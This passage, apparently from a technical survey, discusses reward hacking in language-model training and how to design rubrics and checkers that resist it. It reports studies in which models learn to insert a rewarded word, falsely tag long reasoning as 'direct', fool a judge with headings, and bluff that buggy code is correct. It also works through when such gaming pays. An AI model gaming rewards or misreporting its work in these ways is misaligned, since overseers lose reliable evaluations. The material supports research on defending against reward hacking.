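Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker with several tasks, some of which an employer can measure better than others, and find that workers shift effort towards the measurable tasks. This matters most when tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on another (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) uses a version of this model with productive effort and "window dressing".

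*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) applies this approach to people scored by an algorithm. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) describes their model as one in which people invest effort to raise their scores and the cost of effort is linear. Whether a scoring rule leads to improvement or gaming then depends on which kind of effort raises the score most for its cost.

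For the four-field form, suppose we measure effort in words, and a stock sentence takes 10 words while a real counterargument takes 60. With the probabilities from the group of eight, the stock sentence earns an average of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, or about 0.019 per word. The real counterargument earns an average of 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, or about 0.002 per word. Someone who cared only about the score would use stock sentences in every field. To change that, the auditor has to make stock sentences earn less or make it easier for real answers to earn credit, and adding more fields does neither.

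Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to explain why employers sometimes pay a fixed wage even when they have good, objective measures of output. In training, a developer could similarly keep the Counterargument field but give no reward for it. The analogy is loose because GRPO, unlike their model, does not discourage effort unless the developer limits or penalises length. Reasoning is discouraged instead by how rarely it earns the model credit. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the economic model to AI and argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent there.

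### A planted word and a misleading tag

Bhaskar and colleagues tested how quickly a model learns to produce a meaningless feature that raises its reward. They used GRPO to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which wrote out its thinking first, on the scores of a reward model. They added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward, to the score of any response that contained the word "absolutely". The table gives the share of sampled responses that contained the word.

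| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The bonus worked even though the word was rare at first. If 1% of responses contain the word, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of including at least one of them. With 64 prompts per step, about five groups would contain the word and could reinforce it. The slow start followed by a sudden rise also fits Rad and colleagues' equation, in which change is slowest when nearly all answers are of one kind.

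The thinking model found the bonus sooner, so writing out thoughts didn't protect it. The same researchers also looked for gaming that nobody had planted. After ordinary GRPO training, the share of responses that praised themselves, for example as "a comprehensive response", rose by 22 percentage points in the thinking model and by 11 in the other. Self-praise resembles a label-only field, since it claims a quality that the text may not have.

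A label can also hide reasoning that did take place. Hybrid reasoning models choose between writing out a long chain of reasoning and answering directly. To save computation, developers often give a higher reward for a correct direct answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models exploit this. The checker classifies a response as direct if its first token is the tag that closes the thinking section. Some models produced that tag and then reasoned at length, with phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

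On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the first-stage version of one such model used an average of 10,845 tokens for responses classified as direct and 11,976 for those classified as thinking, so the label no longer marked much difference in length. In the basic reward that Gan and colleagues describe, a correct answer scores 2 if direct and 1 if thinking, and a wrong answer scores −1 if direct and 0 if thinking. If a model reasons in the same way under either label and is right with probability a, the direct label scores 2a − (1 − a) = 3a − 1 on average, and the thinking label scores a. Falsely labeling a response as direct therefore gives a higher average reward whenever the model is right more than half the time.

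### A judge that paid for headings

The gaming was accidental in the case that most resembles a format audit. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained four models on each of four reward mixtures for a project on when models should decline to answer. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

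After about 400 uneventful steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Su examined a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. The judge passed 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference answer or its significant words. Of the answers that passed, 85% contained neither. Su doesn't explain why the judged accuracy was so much lower on this sample than on the training curve, but the judge passed far too many answers on either figure.

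The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections such as "Key context:", "Clarification:" and "Final Answer:". On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses contained third-level headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained fabricated "Key context" sections, compared with at most 13%. Random variation in the judge doesn't explain the result. When Su ran the judge five times on the same SimpleQA answers, 95–97% of them got the same grade every time.

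Su then asked GPT-4o to add structure to several models' answers without changing their content, and had the judge grade them again. The untrained model's judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. This is fairly strong evidence that the judge favoured structure, although GPT-4o might also have corrected some answers, and Su doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the reference answer. Su writes that reformatting barely moved the gaming model's scores, which is true of most of the comparisons, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o did the rewriting.

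The judge prompt that rewarded this style was the long grading template from OpenAI's SimpleQA evaluation, which included worked examples of each grade and rules for special cases such as typos, hedging and numerical tolerance. Su replaced it with a five-line prompt that has the judge decide whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference and lets it reply in one word. Many later runs showed no such gaming, but the other fifteen runs in the original experiment hadn't shown it either. Su also lowered the judge's sampling temperature (how much its replies vary) from 0.5 to 0. The shorter prompt may be safer, but Su didn't test it in a controlled comparison.

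### When a model learns to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the condition for gaming more directly, by varying the reward for an unsupported claim. In one task, the model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to give an input on which the function fails, and it receives a reward of r only if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it receives b without any check, even if the function is buggy.

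Let p be the rate at which the program confirms the model's counterexamples before training. An honest attempt on a buggy function then earns pr on average, and a bluff earns b. In a group of n answers of which k are bluffs, the expected advantage of a bluff is

A_bluff = ((n − k) / n) · (b − pr)

Honesty should therefore survive when pr/b is greater than 1. This version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. Dividing would have moved the threshold, to r = b on one of their models.

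They tested this prediction in seven conditions, across logic puzzles, code and declining to answer maths problems. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest verdicts. The results for one 3-billion-parameter coding model, with p = 0.735 and one run at each ratio, also show the effect of rewarding the honest verdict too much.

| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
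|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, still rising | 97% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

When an honest attempt earned an average of 0.285 and a bluff earned 0.300, a ratio of 0.95, the model stopped reporting bugs within 20 steps. The correct programs in the training data contributed by pushing the model towards the same verdict as the bluff. That push also explains why honesty fell to zero before recovering at a ratio of 1.25. At 3.00, the push was in the opposite direction, and the model began to call correct programs buggy.

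The threshold also moves as the model improves. On the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward that checked the model's justification with a "lottery" that gave rewards at random, at the model's initial success rate. At a ratio of 0.95, all four checked runs recovered from an early fall and ended 68–85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed. Checking had raised the success rate of honest attempts from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to bring the current ratio above 1. The lottery gave the same average reward without checking the content, and it did not produce this improvement.

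The collapsed models could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, since a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training still separated them. The evidence is limited to small models, and most of the measured thresholds rest on a single run at one or both ends. But the result is discouraging for the four-field form. If a stock counterargument always earns 0.25 and a real one earns 0.25 with probability p, the ratio is p, which can't exceed 1.

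### Format rewards that accompany real gains

Rewarding a format can also coincide with better answers, as it did for Liu and colleagues' larger models. The main difference is whether an answer without substance can still earn the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov kept the required format as strict as before but rewarded logic-puzzle verdicts only when their justifications were valid. The models stayed at least 90% honest throughout, and their rate of valid justifications rose from 0.77 to 0.86 on the easier puzzles and from 0.66 to 0.77 on the harder ones.

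Li, Woo and colleagues make the same comparison for brevity in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026). They prove, for a simplified model of GRPO, that when training treats two rewards symmetrically, it converges on whichever is easier to obtain reliably, even if the model initially favours the other. In one example, they asked a small model for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward, the model replied with only "1", which is wrong. When training rewarded brevity only if the answer was correct, the model gave a short derivation and the correct answer, 4. On a larger model, rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts from 0.220 to 0.581. Responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

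Gan and colleagues fixed the reward for hybrid models by using length to check whether responses tagged as direct really were. For each question, they averaged the length of the final solutions in responses that had used thinking, and set the limit for a direct answer at twice that average. A longer response with the direct tag received a reward of −2 even if it was correct. They report that the resulting models used about half as many tokens as the originals and were significantly more accurate, and that fewer than 10% of the responses classified as direct contained hidden reasoning. Length is a good check here because it is closely related to whether a response is direct, but it would be a much weaker check of whether a counterargument is real.

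Tarek and Beheshti's repair is closer to matching surface patterns. They subtract points when the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", or when too much text comes before that section. They report less reward hacking and good accuracy, but a model could avoid the first penalty by padding the reasoning section with irrelevant medical facts.

Developers can also leave the field out of the reward. Bhaskar and colleagues' reward model scored only the final response, not the thinking section. After GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks with thinking and 35.8 when trained the same way without it. In a small blind comparison on 50 prompts, human raters preferred the thinking version of the base Llama model to the non-thinking one 62% of the time. Thinking helped only on certain tasks. On general knowledge, the thinking version of the Instruct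 model did slightly worse, at 70.0 against 71.7.

Even a well-designed reward needs some genuine successes to reinforce. In Rad and colleagues' equation, nothing changes when the share of bad answers is exactly 100%, because the model never samples a good answer to reinforce. But if format earns a separate reward, training can still improve it. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' smallest model learned the tags almost perfectly while its accuracy on the same template stayed at zero.

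## Designing the form and the scoring so that labels alone earn little

A required form can make a model's answers worse, as it did for Liu and colleagues' smallest model, so a designer should first decide where the model will reason and then how to score the fields.

### Reasoning first, form afterwards

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX instead of free text. It tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and gave credit for correct answers even if the formatting was broken. When the prompt requested a format, all six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.6 points on average.

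Developers often enforce a format with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format. For the open-weight models, this raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text. An auditor who counted only valid outputs would have recorded a large improvement, even though the models' answers had become slightly less accurate.

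The loss is much greater when the interface leaves no room for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak OpenAI model, on 100 hard maths problems under four output conditions.

| Output condition | Correct | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| Detailed JSON form | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

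In a function call, the model supplies arguments for a program to use. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to make one, it wrote only the arguments, without reasoning first. When the call was optional, the model used it for 8 of the 100 problems and got 57% right overall.

The detailed form resembles the four-field form, since it has fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, the steps and the final answer. To check whether the longer instructions caused the loss, Fan requested the same content in ordinary prose. GPT-4o-mini averaged 53.7% over three runs with the prose instructions and 34.3% with the JSON form, so most of the loss came from the format. The model lost less with shorter forms, scoring 58.3% with a single reasoning field and 47.1% with a list of structured steps. But a form can also be too short. GPT-4o, the larger model, scored 58.7% with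 one reasoning field and 17.0% with only an answer field.

The remedy is to let the model reason in free text before it fills in the form. Lee and colleagues did this with two calls. In the first, the model answered the question with no mention of a format, and in the second it put that answer into the required structure. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. Letting the model think in a scratchpad before writing the formatted answer raised accuracy in 43 comparisons but lowered it in 11. The two-call method is safer, but it takes longer and uses roughly twice as many tokens.

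Fan recovered most of the loss with a single prompt that told the model to think first and then format its answer. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to the 59.6% it scored in free text. The score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text.

Some newer models may not need this. Lee and colleagues found no average loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano when the prompt requested a format without constrained decoding. Fan's contrary result for Haiku seems to be largely due to a 2,048-token cap on responses, which 49% of Haiku's answers in the detailed form hit. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, within five points of its accuracy in free text.

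In Fan's main experiment, answering in a set format did not lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's score. When Fan later repeated the test with the detailed form, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while its scores under the other conditions stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company served the model. That is possible, but the format itself could also have caused the drop, since only the longest form was affected. An auditor should therefore compare free and formatted answers from the model under audit, using its deployment settings.

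A model that does well in one output format may do poorly in another. Under constrained decoding, GPT-5.4 nano did well in JSON, but in XML its accuracy on maths problems fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The model gave these label-only answers without any training against the checker.

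Forms can also improve reasoning. On the logic puzzles, 16% of one open model's free-text responses were guesses with no reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented most of these guesses. A designer can get this benefit by requiring the model to write out its reasoning in the first call, before it receives the form.

A judge can check the form against the model's reasoning if the model reasons in free text first and fills in the form afterwards. For the clinic question, the model would first work through the appointment figures, and a second call would sort the result into Evidence, Assumptions, Counterargument and Confidence. The second call might invent a counterargument that the first text never mentioned. To discourage this, the designer can tell the model to write "none stated" when the first text has nothing for a field, and keep both texts so that a judge can spot anything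 invented. The auditor can't make this comparison if the first text is a scratchpad that the vendor doesn't disclose.

### What a weighted sum rewards

The next choice is how to combine the verdicts on individual criteria. With a weighted sum, an answer can fail an important criterion and make up the points on several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with rubrics scored this way, each with 20 to 30 criteria that a judge marked separately.

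The researchers scored the model in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Rubric coverage measures how well its answers meet detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they meet separate criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in other text.

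Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. It also made answers about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. Two judging models that compared medical answers without seeing any rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they reached a stable verdict.

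Length alone doesn't explain the drop. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. To find out what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed. The table gives the change in points under the weighted sum, the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups, and ProRubric, the researchers' own method.

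| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important recommendation changed the score no more than paraphrasing the answer did (about one point). Mentioning an extra item raised the score by 7.3 points. A model could therefore improve its score by dropping the main advice and adding a medical term. This test needs no training, so a designer can run it before using the rubric.

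### Grouping criteria

ProRubric divides a checklist into two to five groups, each for one phase of the task. In medical triage, these might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in it:

R = (W₁·g₁ + W₂·g₂ + … + W_K·g_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

Here g is 1 if the answer meets all the criteria in a group and 0 otherwise, W is the total weight of the criteria in that group, and K is the number of groups. Each group's description ends with a failure clause, a sentence naming a fault that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Before training, a language model sorts and rewrites the criteria once for each prompt. The judge then returns one verdict per group.

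To see how grouping changes the incentive, suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria. A model independently meets each of three easy criteria with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1. Under the sum, its expected reward is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.70. If the four criteria form a single group, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.073. The table shows what the model gains by improving on one criterion.

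| Improvement | Gain under the sum | Gain under the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hard criterion, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.073 |
| One easy criterion, from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.008 |

Summing the criteria gives both improvements the same reward, so the model gains more for its effort by perfecting the easy criterion. Scoring them as a group rewards improving the hard criterion nine times as much as improving the easy one. This ratio matters more than the size of the rewards because GRPO removes their scale.

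With grouping, the drawback is that the model rarely earns anything at first. If the pass probability is 0.073, all eight answers in a GRPO group fail about 55% of the time, which leaves the algorithm nothing to reinforce. The researchers had this problem when they put each rubric's criteria into a single group, and about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers received identical rewards.

The results for Qwen3-4B in medicine, averaged over three training runs, suggest that separate scoring of each criterion did much of the damage.

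| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

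ProRubric had higher coverage than the weighted sum and recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. It remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness, but the untrained model has an advantage on this measure because its cautious answers avoid many faults while missing most of the detailed requirements. ProRubric still adds up rewards across groups, so extra material can earn points, and its answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

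The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. The overall score is the simplest, but a developer who uses it can't see which criterion an answer failed. It also worked less well in science, where it and plain grouping each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Failure clauses added 2.3 points in medicine, which is within the variation between runs.

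Imitation scored higher than ProRubric on medical appropriateness and coverage. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on example answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. The imitation model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was 35.1, against 34.7 for ProRubric in the same comparison. But its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's was almost unchanged at 65.1%. A developer with good example answers should probably try imitation before training against a rubric.

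The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced all of these coverage and appropriateness scores. It agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model in medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 33% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80%. The evidence that ProRubric improves on a weighted sum is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves on the untrained model.

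### Where no collapse appeared

The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Both judging models also chose the trained writing model's answers almost every time when they compared answers without a rubric.

Differences in the criteria explain part of this pattern. In medicine, naming an item without analysing it earned about a third as much credit as adding real but unrequested content. In science, naming an item earned no measurable credit, because the criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy. The science model could still raise its score by adding correct but unrequested material, which made its answers less appropriate. Such material could also raise scores under the writing rubric, so the researchers can't fully explain why writing improved. They suggest that the writing model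 may have worked the extra material into its text instead of appending it.

These results are a warning about grouping the four-field form. Suppose the only criteria are that each field contains text, and the designer makes them all-or-nothing. A label-only answer with four stock sentences earns the full score, while a reasoned answer that discusses its assumptions under Evidence earns nothing. Grouping would make gaming more profitable in this case. The group needs at least one criterion that stock sentences fail. For Counterargument, the designer might use three:

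- The field contains text.
- The text mentions a fact about this clinic.
- That fact could lead a reader to doubt the conclusion.

"Some might disagree, but the evidence supports this conclusion" meets only the first criterion, so it earns a third of the points if the criteria are summed and none if they are scored as a group in which all three must be met. The remark that missed appointments fell by a quarter meets all three. A failure clause could add that the group also fails if the sentence would fit any other question equally well.

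### Criteria written against known tricks

Many rubric criteria check only whether an answer contains something. Designers can counter this with negative criteria, which subtract points for known ways of gaming the score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite AdvancedIF, an instruction-following project whose training method adds a fixed set of negative criteria to the reward. They note that writing these criteria takes extra work.

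How well a negative criterion works depends on how often the judge catches the answers it is meant to penalise. Suppose a stock counterargument always earns 0.25 for filling its field, while a real one earns 0.25 only half the time, or 0.125 on average. The designer adds a penalty of 0.25 for counterarguments that would fit any question. If the judge catches 80% of the stock counterarguments and never penalises a real one, a stock one earns 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 on average, less than a real one. But if the model learns wording that the judge catches only 40% of the time, a stock one earns 0.15, more than a real one. With these scores, the penalty works only if the judge catches more than half of the stock counterarguments.

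Penalties in a weighted sum are also weak because an answer can earn the points back on other criteria. One experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and subtracted points for needless tests. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, no better than with the original weights. Only 2.6% of the criteria concerned needless tests, so the experiment was a limited trial of penalties, but it suggests that adjusting weights is a poor substitute for changing how the criteria combine.

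### Attacking the rubric before training

Instead of waiting for a model to find a trick, a designer can search for tricks in advance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this search with a method they call RubricArmor. It begins with a rubric that a language model has written for a question, and then works in rounds:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
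2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric to detect the defect.
4. The method keeps the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row pass without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks, so the repaired rubric also checked the city's location.

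RubricArmor's rubrics correctly ranked 77.09% of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better, averaged over nine test sets. The figure was 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question and 73.97% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing a defective answer, so the attacks had to be concrete to help much. On one group of test sets, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria, not longer rubrics.

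The improvement also depended on the model that wrote the rubrics. On the same test sets, accuracy rose by more than 11 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but by less than one with GLM-5.1, whose initial rubrics already ranked 85.40% of the pairs correctly.

The researchers then trained three models on rubrics from several methods, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For the smallest model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, rose from 15.62% before training to 24.34% with RubricArmor and 22.84% with the next best method. These figures adjust for answer length, so the gains are less likely to come from longer answers. These results are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers didn't track whether the trained models exploited the rubrics.

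RubricArmor's main drawback is that every rubric takes several rounds of model calls, although a developer runs them only once, before training. The method also relies on the quality judge, and if that judge wrongly flags a harmless feature as a defect, the repaired rubric may penalise good answers. A format audit with one fixed form would take little computation, because the designer has only a few criteria to repair and already has a successful attack on the parser in the label-only answer to the clinic question.

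### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the model a stable target. Rubric Dropout leaves a random selection of criteria out of the training reward at every step, always keeping at least three. The rewards for all answers to a prompt use the same criteria, so they remain comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training, scored answers on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. The table compares the peak without dropout with the average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

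| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, about 30% dropped | Late, about 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

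Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than any of the late averages, so a developer who can afford a stronger judge would do better to stop training near the peak. Dropout is most useful when nobody can identify the peak reliably. In the 8-billion-parameter medical experiment, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse late scores than no dropout, so there is a limit to how much a designer can drop. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, which makes the smaller differences uncertain.

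They also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers to a prompt, but in the same experiment this lowered the average late score from 28.2 to 27.0. Revising the weights didn't help in the medical experiment either.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because the model can still earn points for a dropped requirement through its copy. If two criteria say the same thing and the method drops each independently with probability 0.5, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout drops similar criteria together, so both disappear half the time. Yang and colleagues report better scores with it in both subjects and at all three model sizes. The only extra step is sorting the criteria by similarity once before training.

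Dropout can do little for a form with four criteria because it has to keep at least three of them. In the earlier group of eight answers, label-only answers earned credit for every field except Confidence, and reasoned answers earned credit for Evidence and Confidence.

| Criterion dropped | Label-only score | Reasoned score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Assumptions | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
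| Counterargument | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Confidence | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The label-only answers win or tie whichever criterion is dropped. Dropout makes their advantage less regular but never reverses it, because the remaining criteria still don't test for reasoning. Dropout works better on long rubrics where some criteria require substance and a shortcut satisfies only a few of the others.

### Rubrics that change with the model

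Developers can also use what Shan and Shao call self-evolving rubrics. As the model improves during training, the system revises the criteria or the judge using the model's new answers, its failures or changes in preferences between answers. In EvoLM, one of their examples, the system pairs better and worse answers from the model's own output and favours rubrics that help a fixed judge tell them apart. If a model learned to fill the Counterargument field with stock sentences, such a system could add a criterion that those sentences fail.

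Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the model together can create feedback loops, let the criteria drift from their original purpose, and make the system dependent on its evaluator. For example, a judge that favours headings might rate heavily formatted answers higher, and the revised rubric would then reward headings even more.

Changing the criteria also makes scores hard to compare over time. A rise from 70% to 80% could mean that the answers improved or that the new rubric was easier. A developer who updates the rubric should keep a fixed copy of the original and score answers from every stage of training against both that copy and some criteria that are never used in the reward.

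## Testing the checker with answers that contain no reasoning

To measure how often a checker passes answers that contain no reasoning, an auditor can write such answers and run the checker on them, knowing that every pass is an error. The checker's pass rate on real answers doesn't measure this, because nobody knows in advance which of those answers contain reasoning.

### Building the test set

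The auditor starts with questions from the setting being audited and, for each one, a reasoned answer that a person has checked. The auditor then makes six kinds of bad answer from these. The table shows them for the question about missed appointments.

| Type | What the fields contain | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty fields | The four headings, with "N/A" under each | The fields are filled |
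| Copied fields | Four good entries from a question about the clinic's heating bill | The content is relevant |
| Generic filler | "I reviewed all the relevant figures carefully", and similar sentences | The content is relevant |
| Irrelevant padding | Generic filler followed by ten true sentences about the clinic's opening hours | The content is relevant |
| Reversed claim | The reasoned answer, except that bookings "rose by a quarter" | The content is correct |
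| Deleted step | The reasoned answer without the two percentages | The content supports the conclusion |

An answer with copied fields should pass a check that every field is filled in but fail a check for relevance. The auditor should therefore write down the expected verdict for each answer before running the checker.

When the auditor reverses claims or deletes steps in a good answer, they can compare its scores before and after the damage. *RubricsTree* (2026), a framework for evaluating health assistants, defines two measures for this comparison. The detection rate is the share of items whose score drops at all, and the mean penalty is the average relative drop. Suppose five answers score 4 out of 4, and their damaged versions score 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The detection rate is 60% and the mean penalty is 20%. A negative mean penalty would mean the damage raised scores on average.

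The set also needs answers that contain real reasoning in unusual formats, because otherwise a checker that failed every answer would get a perfect score. The auditor can put the same reasoning in a plain paragraph or a table, rename "Counterargument" to "Objection", or move the objection into the Evidence field. If the checker is supposed to measure reasoning, failing any of these answers is also an error.

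In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) show how much this can change a comparison of judges. They took maths solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model replace one step in each with an illogical one. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the bad steps and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, caught 92.0%. But DeepSeek also rejected 29.6% of the original, correct steps, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives J in Rad and colleagues' equation, which is 65.1 points for DeepSeek and 81.6 for o4-mini, so o4-mini is the better judge by 16.5 points.

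A person should also confirm that the bad answers deserve to fail. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers and asked 12 clinical reviewers to examine 117 of them, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers. If a fifth of the supposedly bad answers are acceptable, some of the passes counted as the checker's errors are correct.

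The checker should run exactly as it will in the audit, with the same prompt, model version and settings, and the same program to read the verdict. The auditor should keep some of the test answers unused until all repairs to the checker are finished, since a repaired checker will do well on the answers that prompted the repair.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the checker passes none of 300 independent label-only answers. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is

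p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the checker passes none of 300 answers that contain no reasoning, the auditor can report a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its pass rate for such answers. When there are no passes, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives almost the same figure. One pass raises the bound to about 1.6%, and five raise it to about 3.5%.

This bound applies to the mixture of answers in the test. If the 300 answers include 50 of each type, the bound for any one type is 5.8%, and a model in training has to learn only one type that works. Testing 300 answers of each type is better. The types can share the same 300 questions as long as the auditor calculates each type's rate separately.

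Ten rewordings of the same filler on each of 30 questions make 300 answers, but the results may not be independent, because the judge may treat all ten rewordings alike. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%. Running the judge several times on the same answer adds even less information. Su's judge, for example, almost always gave the same grade when it regraded an answer.

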